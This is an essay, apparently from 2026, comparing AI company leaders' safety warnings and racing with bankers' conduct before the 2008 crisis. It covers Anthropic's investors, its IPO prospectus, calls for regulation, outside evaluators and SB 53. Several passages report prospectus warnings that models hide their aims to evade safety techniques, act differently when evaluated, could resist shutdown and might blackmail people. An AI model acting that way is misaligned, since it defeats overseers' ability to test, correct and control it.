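The employees who signed the July letter on pacing wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party, and did not ask their own companies to stop alone. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying, "They don't want a pause." According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, but he too asked for companies to coordinate.

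Bank traders also had more to lose from a pause than AI researchers do. A trader's bonus depended on the deals he made that year, so a year without deals might cost him most of his pay. Many Anthropic employees hold shares or options, which keep their value through a six-week delay if investors stay calm. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company is now moving more than 100 people into safety work. Some of them had been working on making its models more capable, and if many resign in the coming months, that would support Prince's argument.

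The threat that staff will leave is currently a weak reason for AI leaders to keep racing. Public resignations and letters have pushed these leaders to sound more alarmed and to ask for rules.

### What do the investors want?

Investors compared the banks' results every quarter, and a chief executive who fell behind his rivals risked his job. AI companies need much more money from investors relative to their size, because they sign contracts for computing power years before they have the revenue to pay for it.

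Since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has promised to spend $417 billion or more on rented computing hardware. If its revenue stayed at the level of early 2026, the company would need almost 13 years to take in that much. Including planned contracts and those Anthropic could cancel nearly doubles the total, which is probably why The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives almost $900 billion. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

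Anthropic also agreed to pay Musk's company up to $120.5 billion, with payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, so the monthly payments would equal nearly half its sales at that rate. Musk's company is a direct competitor, and Musk had said in September that Amodei was right.

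Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of the company and Google around 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Chipmakers including Nvidia and Broadcom bought shares alongside the November offering. All of them earn more if Anthropic keeps buying computing power.

These contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep growing, but a training pause would not idle all its computers, because the company also needs them to serve customers and do safety research. Its financing is much safer than Bear Stearns's, which depended on renewing tens of billions of dollars in loans every night. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. A bank leader who admitted to serious danger might lose his funding within days, whereas Amodei can say, without starting a run, that his products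 might cause a catastrophe.

Several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent in reaction to his September essay. Munster thought investors had overreacted, because competition would keep any slowdown small, like a car easing from 200 miles an hour to 195. The fall did little to deter buyers two months later, when Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. They closed 17 percent higher on the first day.

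When Anthropic sold those shares, it gave investors the unusual warning that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning appeared in its prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic also told investors that people inside the company shared this concern. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

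Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated making AI behave as an ordinary business difficulty, and played down how much it would give up for safety. Both readings may be right, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's essays. Companies also have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of. Still, no bank leader in 2007 told investors anything comparable about his own products.

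Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day it announced that it was delaying its next model. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. As Tech Trenches pointed out, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forces index funds to buy. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. But investors at least did not punish the company for the delay.

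They would find it hard to remove Amodei in any case. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. On the day of the listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The special share lets him make such a promise at less risk to his job than Prince could have. He and his six co-founders also own about a tenth of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so resisting business pressure partly means setting aside their own financial interests.

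OpenAI has put off its own share offering until 2027. Yeni Şafak reported that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic's offering. Business Standard had written in September that Altman might delay because of growing concerns about safety. Waiting to see how a competitor's shares sell is ordinary business, so the delay is poor evidence of caution unless safety concerns also influenced the decision.

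Investors' money and the contracts it pays for push AI companies to keep building, much as quarterly comparisons pushed the banks to keep lending. But investors have not made AI leaders reassure people.

### Asking the government to restrain everyone

Prince asked regulators over dinner in June 2007 to consider stopping the banks from taking such risks. AI leaders make this request publicly, repeatedly and in much more detail. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments dealing with AI to Treebeard, the wise talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

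His November essay proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test it, and the regulator could block a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Evaluators would work inside every company. The last two principles, which concern speed, are the waiting period before a new model helps build the next and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless their safety has improved to match.

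Prince worried that competition law forbade the banks to stop together, and Amodei has given a similar reason for involving the government. He wrote in September that some forms of coordination between AI companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Vice-President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. He suspects they want rules that will protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Jack Dorsey of Block had the same worry about limits negotiated by the leading companies. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote.

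Amodei's own writing gives the critics some support. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies make AI safer "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Hindustan Times interpreted Amodei's wish to stop Chinese companies from copying American models as a request to ban competitors.

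Amodei had expected to be accused of regulatory capture and wrote that Anthropic would keep arguing for regulation anyway. A better reply is that Anthropic gave evaluators access and delayed a model before any law required it to, which a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would not need to do.

Anthropic is also asking for power to go to a government that has treated it as an enemy. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass surveillance in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a national security risk, and the two sides are still in court over it. A company hoping for friendly regulators would probably have avoided that fight.

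Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks thought coordination might help open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. If he is right, the rules would hurt the companies asking for them.

These replies answer Vance better on outside evaluation than on speed limits, which would obviously benefit a company with a lead. But a rule can be good even if it benefits the company asking for it. Prince was right that the loans were poor, even though the order he asked for would also have helped Citigroup. If all the banks had tightened together, they could have demanded better terms from private equity firms.

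The parallel is strong here, though the government's response differed. Officials never gave Prince the order he wanted, but they did not dispute that banks should be careful, whereas Trump and Vance publicly rejected much of the AI companies' case.

### Who can check what the companies say?

Bank supervisors worked inside Citigroup and raised no objection to the super-senior slices, partly because they relied on the same ratings and internal reports as its managers. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for the evaluators he proposed, who would report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

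Officials depend on AI companies for information at least as much as they depended on banks before 2008. The government cannot tell from outside what an unreleased model can do. Even the November delay is hard to check, because Anthropic is the only source for the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough, as Tech Trenches complained. An evaluator working inside the company could look at the training schedule, which is a point in favor of Amodei's plan.

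Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, with encouraging results so far. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and reported that AI itself accounted for much of the speed-up. It had already published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. In both cases outsiders told the public something worrying, whereas officials in early 2007 mostly repeated the banks' reassurance about subprime.

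But the companies let METR in voluntarily. Bank examiners had legal powers but did not use them in time. Evaluators without such powers can publish a warning but cannot make a company act on it. A company that chooses its evaluators could also favor lenient ones, though METR has not been lenient. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's November proposal, which includes licensed testers and a law, partly meets this objection.

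A harder problem is that the companies may know less than they think. Prince learned about the slices months after his staff had decided to keep them. Anthropic warned investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so it could lose sight of its own operations. It said models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that it might become less able to measure their behavior. New models might also arrive too quickly for it to test them properly. Evaluators who rely on Anthropic's records and tools would then share its blind spots, much as the examiners shared Citigroup's.

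The resemblance to banking is only partial, because officials' dependence on AI companies has not made them agree with the companies. In 2007, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve shared the banks' optimism. The Trump administration depends on AI companies for facts about their models but dismisses their warnings, so it may ignore an accurate warning.

### Sounding alarmed while racing

Most of the pressures on the bankers pushed their words and actions in the same direction. A bank that wanted to keep selling loans had to speak well of them, and a bank that borrowed overnight had to sound safe. Short leads over competitors and computing contracts push AI leaders to keep building, but other pressures push them to talk about the danger. The staff who speak up want to hear that the danger is real, and a leader who wants the government to restrain the whole industry has to explain why. Investors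 have so far tolerated such statements.

We should therefore expect AI leaders to sound alarmed, ask for collective limits and keep releasing models. This happened in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* noted that Anthropic released its most powerful model yet ten days after Amodei's call to slow down. The company released two more models ten days before it sold its shares.

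This pattern alone does not prove that the alarm is insincere. Someone who believed that AI might kill everybody, and that competitors would build it anyway, could behave this way, but so could someone who only wanted to look responsible.

Prince's remark was already partly of this kind. He named the danger, refused to stop while others continued, and had privately asked regulators to stop everybody. This makes him look more like Amodei than like Joseph Cassano at AIG, who could hardly imagine losing a dollar. But Prince thought the danger was some way off, while Amodei put his in the next six to twelve months.

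Some people in the AI industry talk about timing as Prince did, but they are talking about money. Newcomer reported that 80 percent of those who answered a live poll at an AI conference in San Francisco in November said the industry was in a bubble, and that most thought it was a problem for next year or later.

A leader who promises to slow down if everybody else does gives up nothing until everybody else agrees. Tech Trenches wrote that Anthropic would never have to keep its June pledge, because one competitor would always refuse. The delay announced in November is better evidence of what Amodei believes, since it does not depend on his rivals. He has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. If OpenAI or Google has released something better by then and Anthropic still waits, it will have done what Prince said no bank could do.

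## Where does the comparison fail?

Bank leaders and AI leaders describe the pressure from competitors in similar words, but their situations differ in many other ways. Most obviously, the bankers told people there was little to fear, while several AI leaders say there is a great deal to fear.

### Alarm instead of reassurance

Some explanations for bank leaders' reassurances don't apply to AI leaders' warnings. A bank leader who feared a run or had loans to sell had reasons to reassure people and none to alarm them.

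Reputational herding still applies, because it explains only why people agree. In the earlier example, Ben followed Anna when she said "safe", even though his own evidence pointed to danger. If Anna says "dangerous" and Ben's evidence points to safety, the calculation is the same, and he says "dangerous" too.

Bank leaders and AI leaders differ in which mistake would hurt their reputations more. A bank leader who warned of a crash in 2005 would have looked foolish while his rivals announced record profits every quarter. An AI leader who puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent won't look foolish after a quiet year, because he also thinks things will probably go well. But if he calls the danger imaginary and AI agents then shut down a country's hospitals, people will quote him. A leader who cares only about his reputation may therefore find alarm the safer choice once a few competitors have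 made it. This is a guess about motives, and it doesn't fit Huang or Zuckerberg, who publicly disagreed with the warnings and do not seem to have suffered for it.

AI leaders also reassure people about their own companies. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, in their spending on data centers. He thought Anthropic would be stable in almost all scenarios but could not say the same of others, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. He was talking about finances and may be right, but Angelo Mozilo made much the same comparison between Countrywide and weaker lenders in July 2007.

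Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that their company was "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain from AI and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The bankers said the trouble was in somebody else's business, whereas Anthropic's founders say that the whole industry is dangerous and that their company is part of the solution. A modern equivalent of the 2007 reassurances is therefore more likely to be found in what AI companies say about their own safeguards, where the temptation to sound confident is much the same.

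### Does alarm advertise the product?

Some critics think that AI leaders, unlike bankers, can bring in money by expressing worry. Michael Burry, who made his name by betting against subprime mortgages before 2008, wrote on September 14 that "competition is coming up fast" and that a slowdown would help the companies already in front. He thought "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" was the kind of boast that helps sell shares, and that it covered up slower growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Valuation At $965B Could Swallow Domino’s, Clorox* (2026).

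Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks, who had called pacing "a ninja move", also told CNBC that a slowdown was "unrealistic" and the risk of extinction "extremely small" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*). In November he complained that the heads of the leading AI companies were feeding an "unnaturally negative" story about the technology (Morganbesser, *AI leaders helping drive ‘unnaturally negative’ narrative, Palo Alto Networks CEO says*). The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because alarm can be both a clever commercial move and bad for the industry's image only if the leading companies gain at the expense of the rest.

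In October 2025, long before any company was close to selling shares, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks answered, "go ahead." He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier and could slow down without anybody's permission. He added that they had selfish reasons to do it, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could bring enormous lawsuits, and after the Hugging Face attack customers wanted reliability more than raw power. If the companies demanded regulation as a condition of slowing down, he wrote in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, it would look like blackmail.

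Sacks's argument is harder to answer than Burry's because it holds even if the danger is real. Someone who believes his warning has a reason to act on it regardless of what his competitors do. But Sacks weakened the argument a day later by telling CBS that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). By the same reasoning, two companies that stopped alone would lose the lead to their American rivals.

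At least two of these critics had money at stake. Burry had bought options that pay out if AI-related shares fall, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing*. A slowdown would probably have helped those bets, so he was not simply protecting them when he dismissed the idea. Arora's company has agreed to pay $4.5 billion for a firm that helps customers run open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products (Asianet Newsable, *PANW Stock Surges 8% Overnight*).

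The first stock market reaction does not look like a response to good advertising. 罗 (2026) reported in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* that the main index of American chip shares fell 5.9 percent on Monday, September 14, its worst day since July 1. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*.

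The fall in share prices is weaker evidence than it seems. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that day, and investors were waiting for a decision by the Federal Reserve (Business Standard (2026), *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers*). The losses were also mostly among companies that supply AI developers. Nvidia dropped by more than 3 percent, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose because investors thought they might profit from spending less (Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Before the markets opened, one strategist had said that slower progress would give AI companies time to earn money from what they had already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026), *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that could fall, and Arora's Palo Alto Networks gained 13.1 percent.

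The history of Amodei's warnings is better evidence against Burry. Amodei had been sounding alarmed for years before Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale on June 1, although the timing of his essay, fifteen weeks after the filing, seems to fit Burry's explanation. In Big Technology's interview *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said that he wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems grew more powerful. Anthropic was then worth $61 billion, a small fraction of its value when it listed.

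According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, Altman said OpenAI postponed its share sale because the focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment" to list, but Burry thought a delay would also strengthen the story that the technology was awesomely powerful. If selling shares and postponing a sale both count as evidence of hype, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it.

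The critics also leave out the legal risk of warning publicly about catastrophe. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. What a defendant knew is often hard to prove. Mozilo's worries became evidence only after investigators obtained his emails, whereas Amodei publishes his. An executive who wanted only to excite investors could have made claims that carried less legal risk.

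Sacks's charge that the companies want to burden their rivals is harder to dismiss, partly because the evidence about Anthropic's lobbying is mixed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of opposing several stricter proposals, including independent agencies and rules that regulators could enforce before any harm occurred. If so, Anthropic was not trying to burden its competitors with as much regulation as possible, but a company trying to capture regulators would also support only the rules that suited it.

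Albergotti, a technology editor who has spent years judging corporate statements, concluded in 2025 that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere, but thought this made matters worse, because a worried company that builds AI anyway makes building it look acceptable for anybody. Commercial advantage has probably affected how loudly and when AI leaders give their warnings, but their fear seems to predate that advantage.

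### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Merrill Lynch's July 2007 reassurance held up only until October. New figures on house prices came out every month, and banks reported their results every quarter. People who doubted the bankers could also bet against mortgage securities, as Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Paulson & Co. did.

Nobody can bet usefully on extinction. Mowshowitz pointed out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, so their prices may reflect the chance that the company goes bankrupt but contain almost no information about whether humanity survives. There is no base rate either. Economists could count 112 lending booms and see how many ended in a banking crisis, but there is no record of an earlier civilization building machines smarter than itself.

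Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about which forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 25 percent, another puts it at 5 percent, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If the risk is the same every year, the first forecast implies about a 2.8 percent chance each year and the second about 0.5 percent. After one year without a catastrophe, the first forecaster still has a 49 percent chance of being right, and after ten such years, 44 percent. A catastrophe would end the argument, but it might also kill everyone.

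This protects people who reassure as much as people who warn. Arora's "extremely small" is no easier to check than Amodei's estimate, which Nolan gives as between 10 and 25 percent.

Some of the forecasts have dates. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet between March and September 2027, which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he wrote only that the agents "could be capable" of it, so if nothing happens, he can reasonably say that such a swarm was possible and that his warning helped to prevent it. A fairer test would be for outside evaluators to measure how much of a large simulated network the newest models can take over.

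Even that test has a weakness the banks never faced, because an AI model might behave better when it is being evaluated and a mortgage can't. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that models might recognize when someone was evaluating them, which created "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

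Early evidence did less to make the bankers honest than one might expect, because AIG still sounded confident a year after Countrywide reported falling house prices. AI leaders have had less decisive evidence, such as the Hugging Face attack, yet within eight months Amodei changed his mind about a substantial slowdown.

### Who pays if they are wrong?

Bank leaders could hope for a government rescue if their bank failed, but no government can rescue people from extinction. Collective moral hazard therefore cannot explain why an AI leader would accept that risk.

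The comparison may still apply to a purely financial collapse. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government should "backstop" loans for the company's data centers, and later took it back, according to Storyboard18. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reported that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's almost $900 billion of commitments falls due within a year. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, told The Straits Times that leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if demand for AI grew more slowly than expected. If several AI companies failed together, they would hurt their lenders, chip suppliers and cloud companies at once, and officials might feel they had to help. The prospect of that help gives companies a reason to overbuild when their rivals do, but no reason to talk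 about catastrophe.

Many disasters would be worse than a bankruptcy but short of the end of the world, and somebody would have to pay for them. If a swarm of Anthropic's agents did $400 billion of damage and the company handed over all of its roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $268 billion unless insurance covered it. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company's owners can lose no more than they put in, so the rest of the damage falls on others without any government having to decide on a rescue.

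Extinction looks different because the leader would die too, which should make him careful. But he bears a tiny share of that loss, as one of eight billion people, and would receive a large share of the profit if all went well. He may also think he isn't adding to the danger. For example, he might believe the risk is 10 percent whether or not he builds advanced AI, because a rival will build it if he doesn't. He would then expect that giving up would cost him a fortune without making anyone safer.

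Every company near the frontier can argue at once that the risk would be the same without it. Prince argued similarly that the bad buyout loans would get made with or without Citigroup. The argument is weak because it assumes the risk stays fixed, when each extra competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. If one more company raises the risk of everyone dying only from 10 to 11 percent, that adds 80 million expected deaths.

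### What they wrote in private

Prince's letter to his board and Mozilo's emails were gloomier than what the two men told the public. The closest equivalent for AI leaders is the years of emails that became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, some as court exhibits and some published by OpenAI in its own defense. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and others of abandoning its charitable purpose.

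Altman's private view in 2015 matched his public one. In February, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

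Altman had no AI company, staff or investors to please when he raised the alarm, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the alarm began as a way of selling shares. Prince was also already running a large lending business at Citigroup when he said that somebody else would make the loans, whereas Altman used the same kind of argument to justify entering the race.

The emails do show a gap between public and private statements, but it concerns openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, told his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, because he worried that sharing everything could help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system. Until then, he thought, openness was useful for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." Like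 bank investors, the public heard the more comfortable message, while the founders kept part of their worry to themselves.

In September 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that Musk's plan could give him "absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. In private notes from that period, which later became evidence, Brockman asked what would get him to a fortune of $1 billion.

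Power and money evidently mattered more to these people than their public statements suggested, but their fear of the technology may still have been sincere. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in the same email that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and they suspected that their own colleagues were capable of creating one.

Outsiders have seen much less of Amodei's and Hassabis's private writing than of the bank leaders' private messages. Amodei's early published work was calmer than his recent essays. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote while at Google, argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. His language became more alarmed as Anthropic grew richer, which fits Burry's argument, but AI also became far more powerful over the same ten years.

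These documents are also old, and the people who released them were trying to win a lawsuit. Showing that an AI leader did what Mozilo did would require a private message from 2026 in which he said the danger was much greater, or his safeguards much weaker, than he was telling the public. Burry would be looking for a message saying that the danger was nonsense. The best-known emails from the OpenAI lawsuit contain nothing like that.

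### What the prospectus told investors

American securities law treats forecasts differently from statements about the present. The $13 billion figure Citigroup gave investors described what it owned, and it misled them whether or not anyone expected losses. Opinions are harder to challenge in court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a share offering does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the speaker did not hold the opinion or misled them by omitting facts about its basis. An executive who assured investors that his loans were prudent after writing that he was "flying blind" would have trouble defending himself under this rule.

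A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, gives forecasts extra protection. Investors generally cannot sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labels it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbor covers much of what chief executives say on earnings calls, but it excludes initial public offerings. Investors who buy in an initial public offering can also sue the company over a materially misleading prospectus without showing that anybody meant to mislead them. A company about to list therefore has good reason to describe every danger and avoid boasting.

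That partly explains why Anthropic gave investors 93 pages of risks. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, gave them 38. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta when it listed (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines are not generally expected to cause a catastrophe, wrote 50,400.

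The wording of Anthropic's filing matters more than its length. Anthropic named the danger to humanity outright, and Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard, thought that few if any companies had ever warned investors of human extinction. Anthropic also warned that its models could resist being shut down and might try to blackmail people. But it often described the harm in terms of the effect on the company, warning for example that its business could suffer if AI progressed beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. A commentary by The State of AI, published before the filing, was therefore half right in predicting that lawyers would translate catastrophe into ordinary business risks such as lawsuits, regulation and damage to the company's reputation.

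In his speeches, Amodei has given the public a probability of catastrophe and a period in which a swarm might be able to seize the internet. The prospectus, by contrast, presented catastrophe as a possibility, especially if people misused or weaponized AI or let it act with too little supervision. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required. The two statements are compatible only if the safety work keeps up with the releases.

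If Amodei believed that talk of extinction helped sell shares, he probably would not have played it down in the prospectus. This is evidence against Burry's theory, but it is not decisive, because lawyers have a large say in what prospectuses contain and newspapers spread the frightening phrases anyway.

Few other companies' filings can be usefully compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June, so investors cannot yet compare that draft with Altman's warnings. SpaceX went public three months before Reuters called Anthropic's warning extraordinary, which suggests that SpaceX's prospectus contained nothing as stark, despite Musk's public warnings.

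### A law about catastrophe statements

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so depositors and members of the public misled by a bank's reassurance had to rely on other laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects a wider audience. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage that risk.

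The act counts harms far smaller than extinction as catastrophic. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The act also requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and protects certain employees who report serious dangers, as Richard Bowen did at Citigroup.

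SB 53 would apply most easily to a reassurance that a company could check against its own records. If a developer announced that its safeguards had passed a test they had failed, California's attorney general could use the test results to prove the statement false. The act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Cassano could probably have argued for that exemption by citing his severe-recession tests and AAA ratings.

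The rule also forbids exaggeration, so a chief executive who invented a danger to impress investors could be breaking it. That would be hard to enforce, because an estimate of a 10 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe is an opinion that nobody can disprove, and a court would first have to decide whether a personal essay counts as a statement by the company.

The largest developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales.
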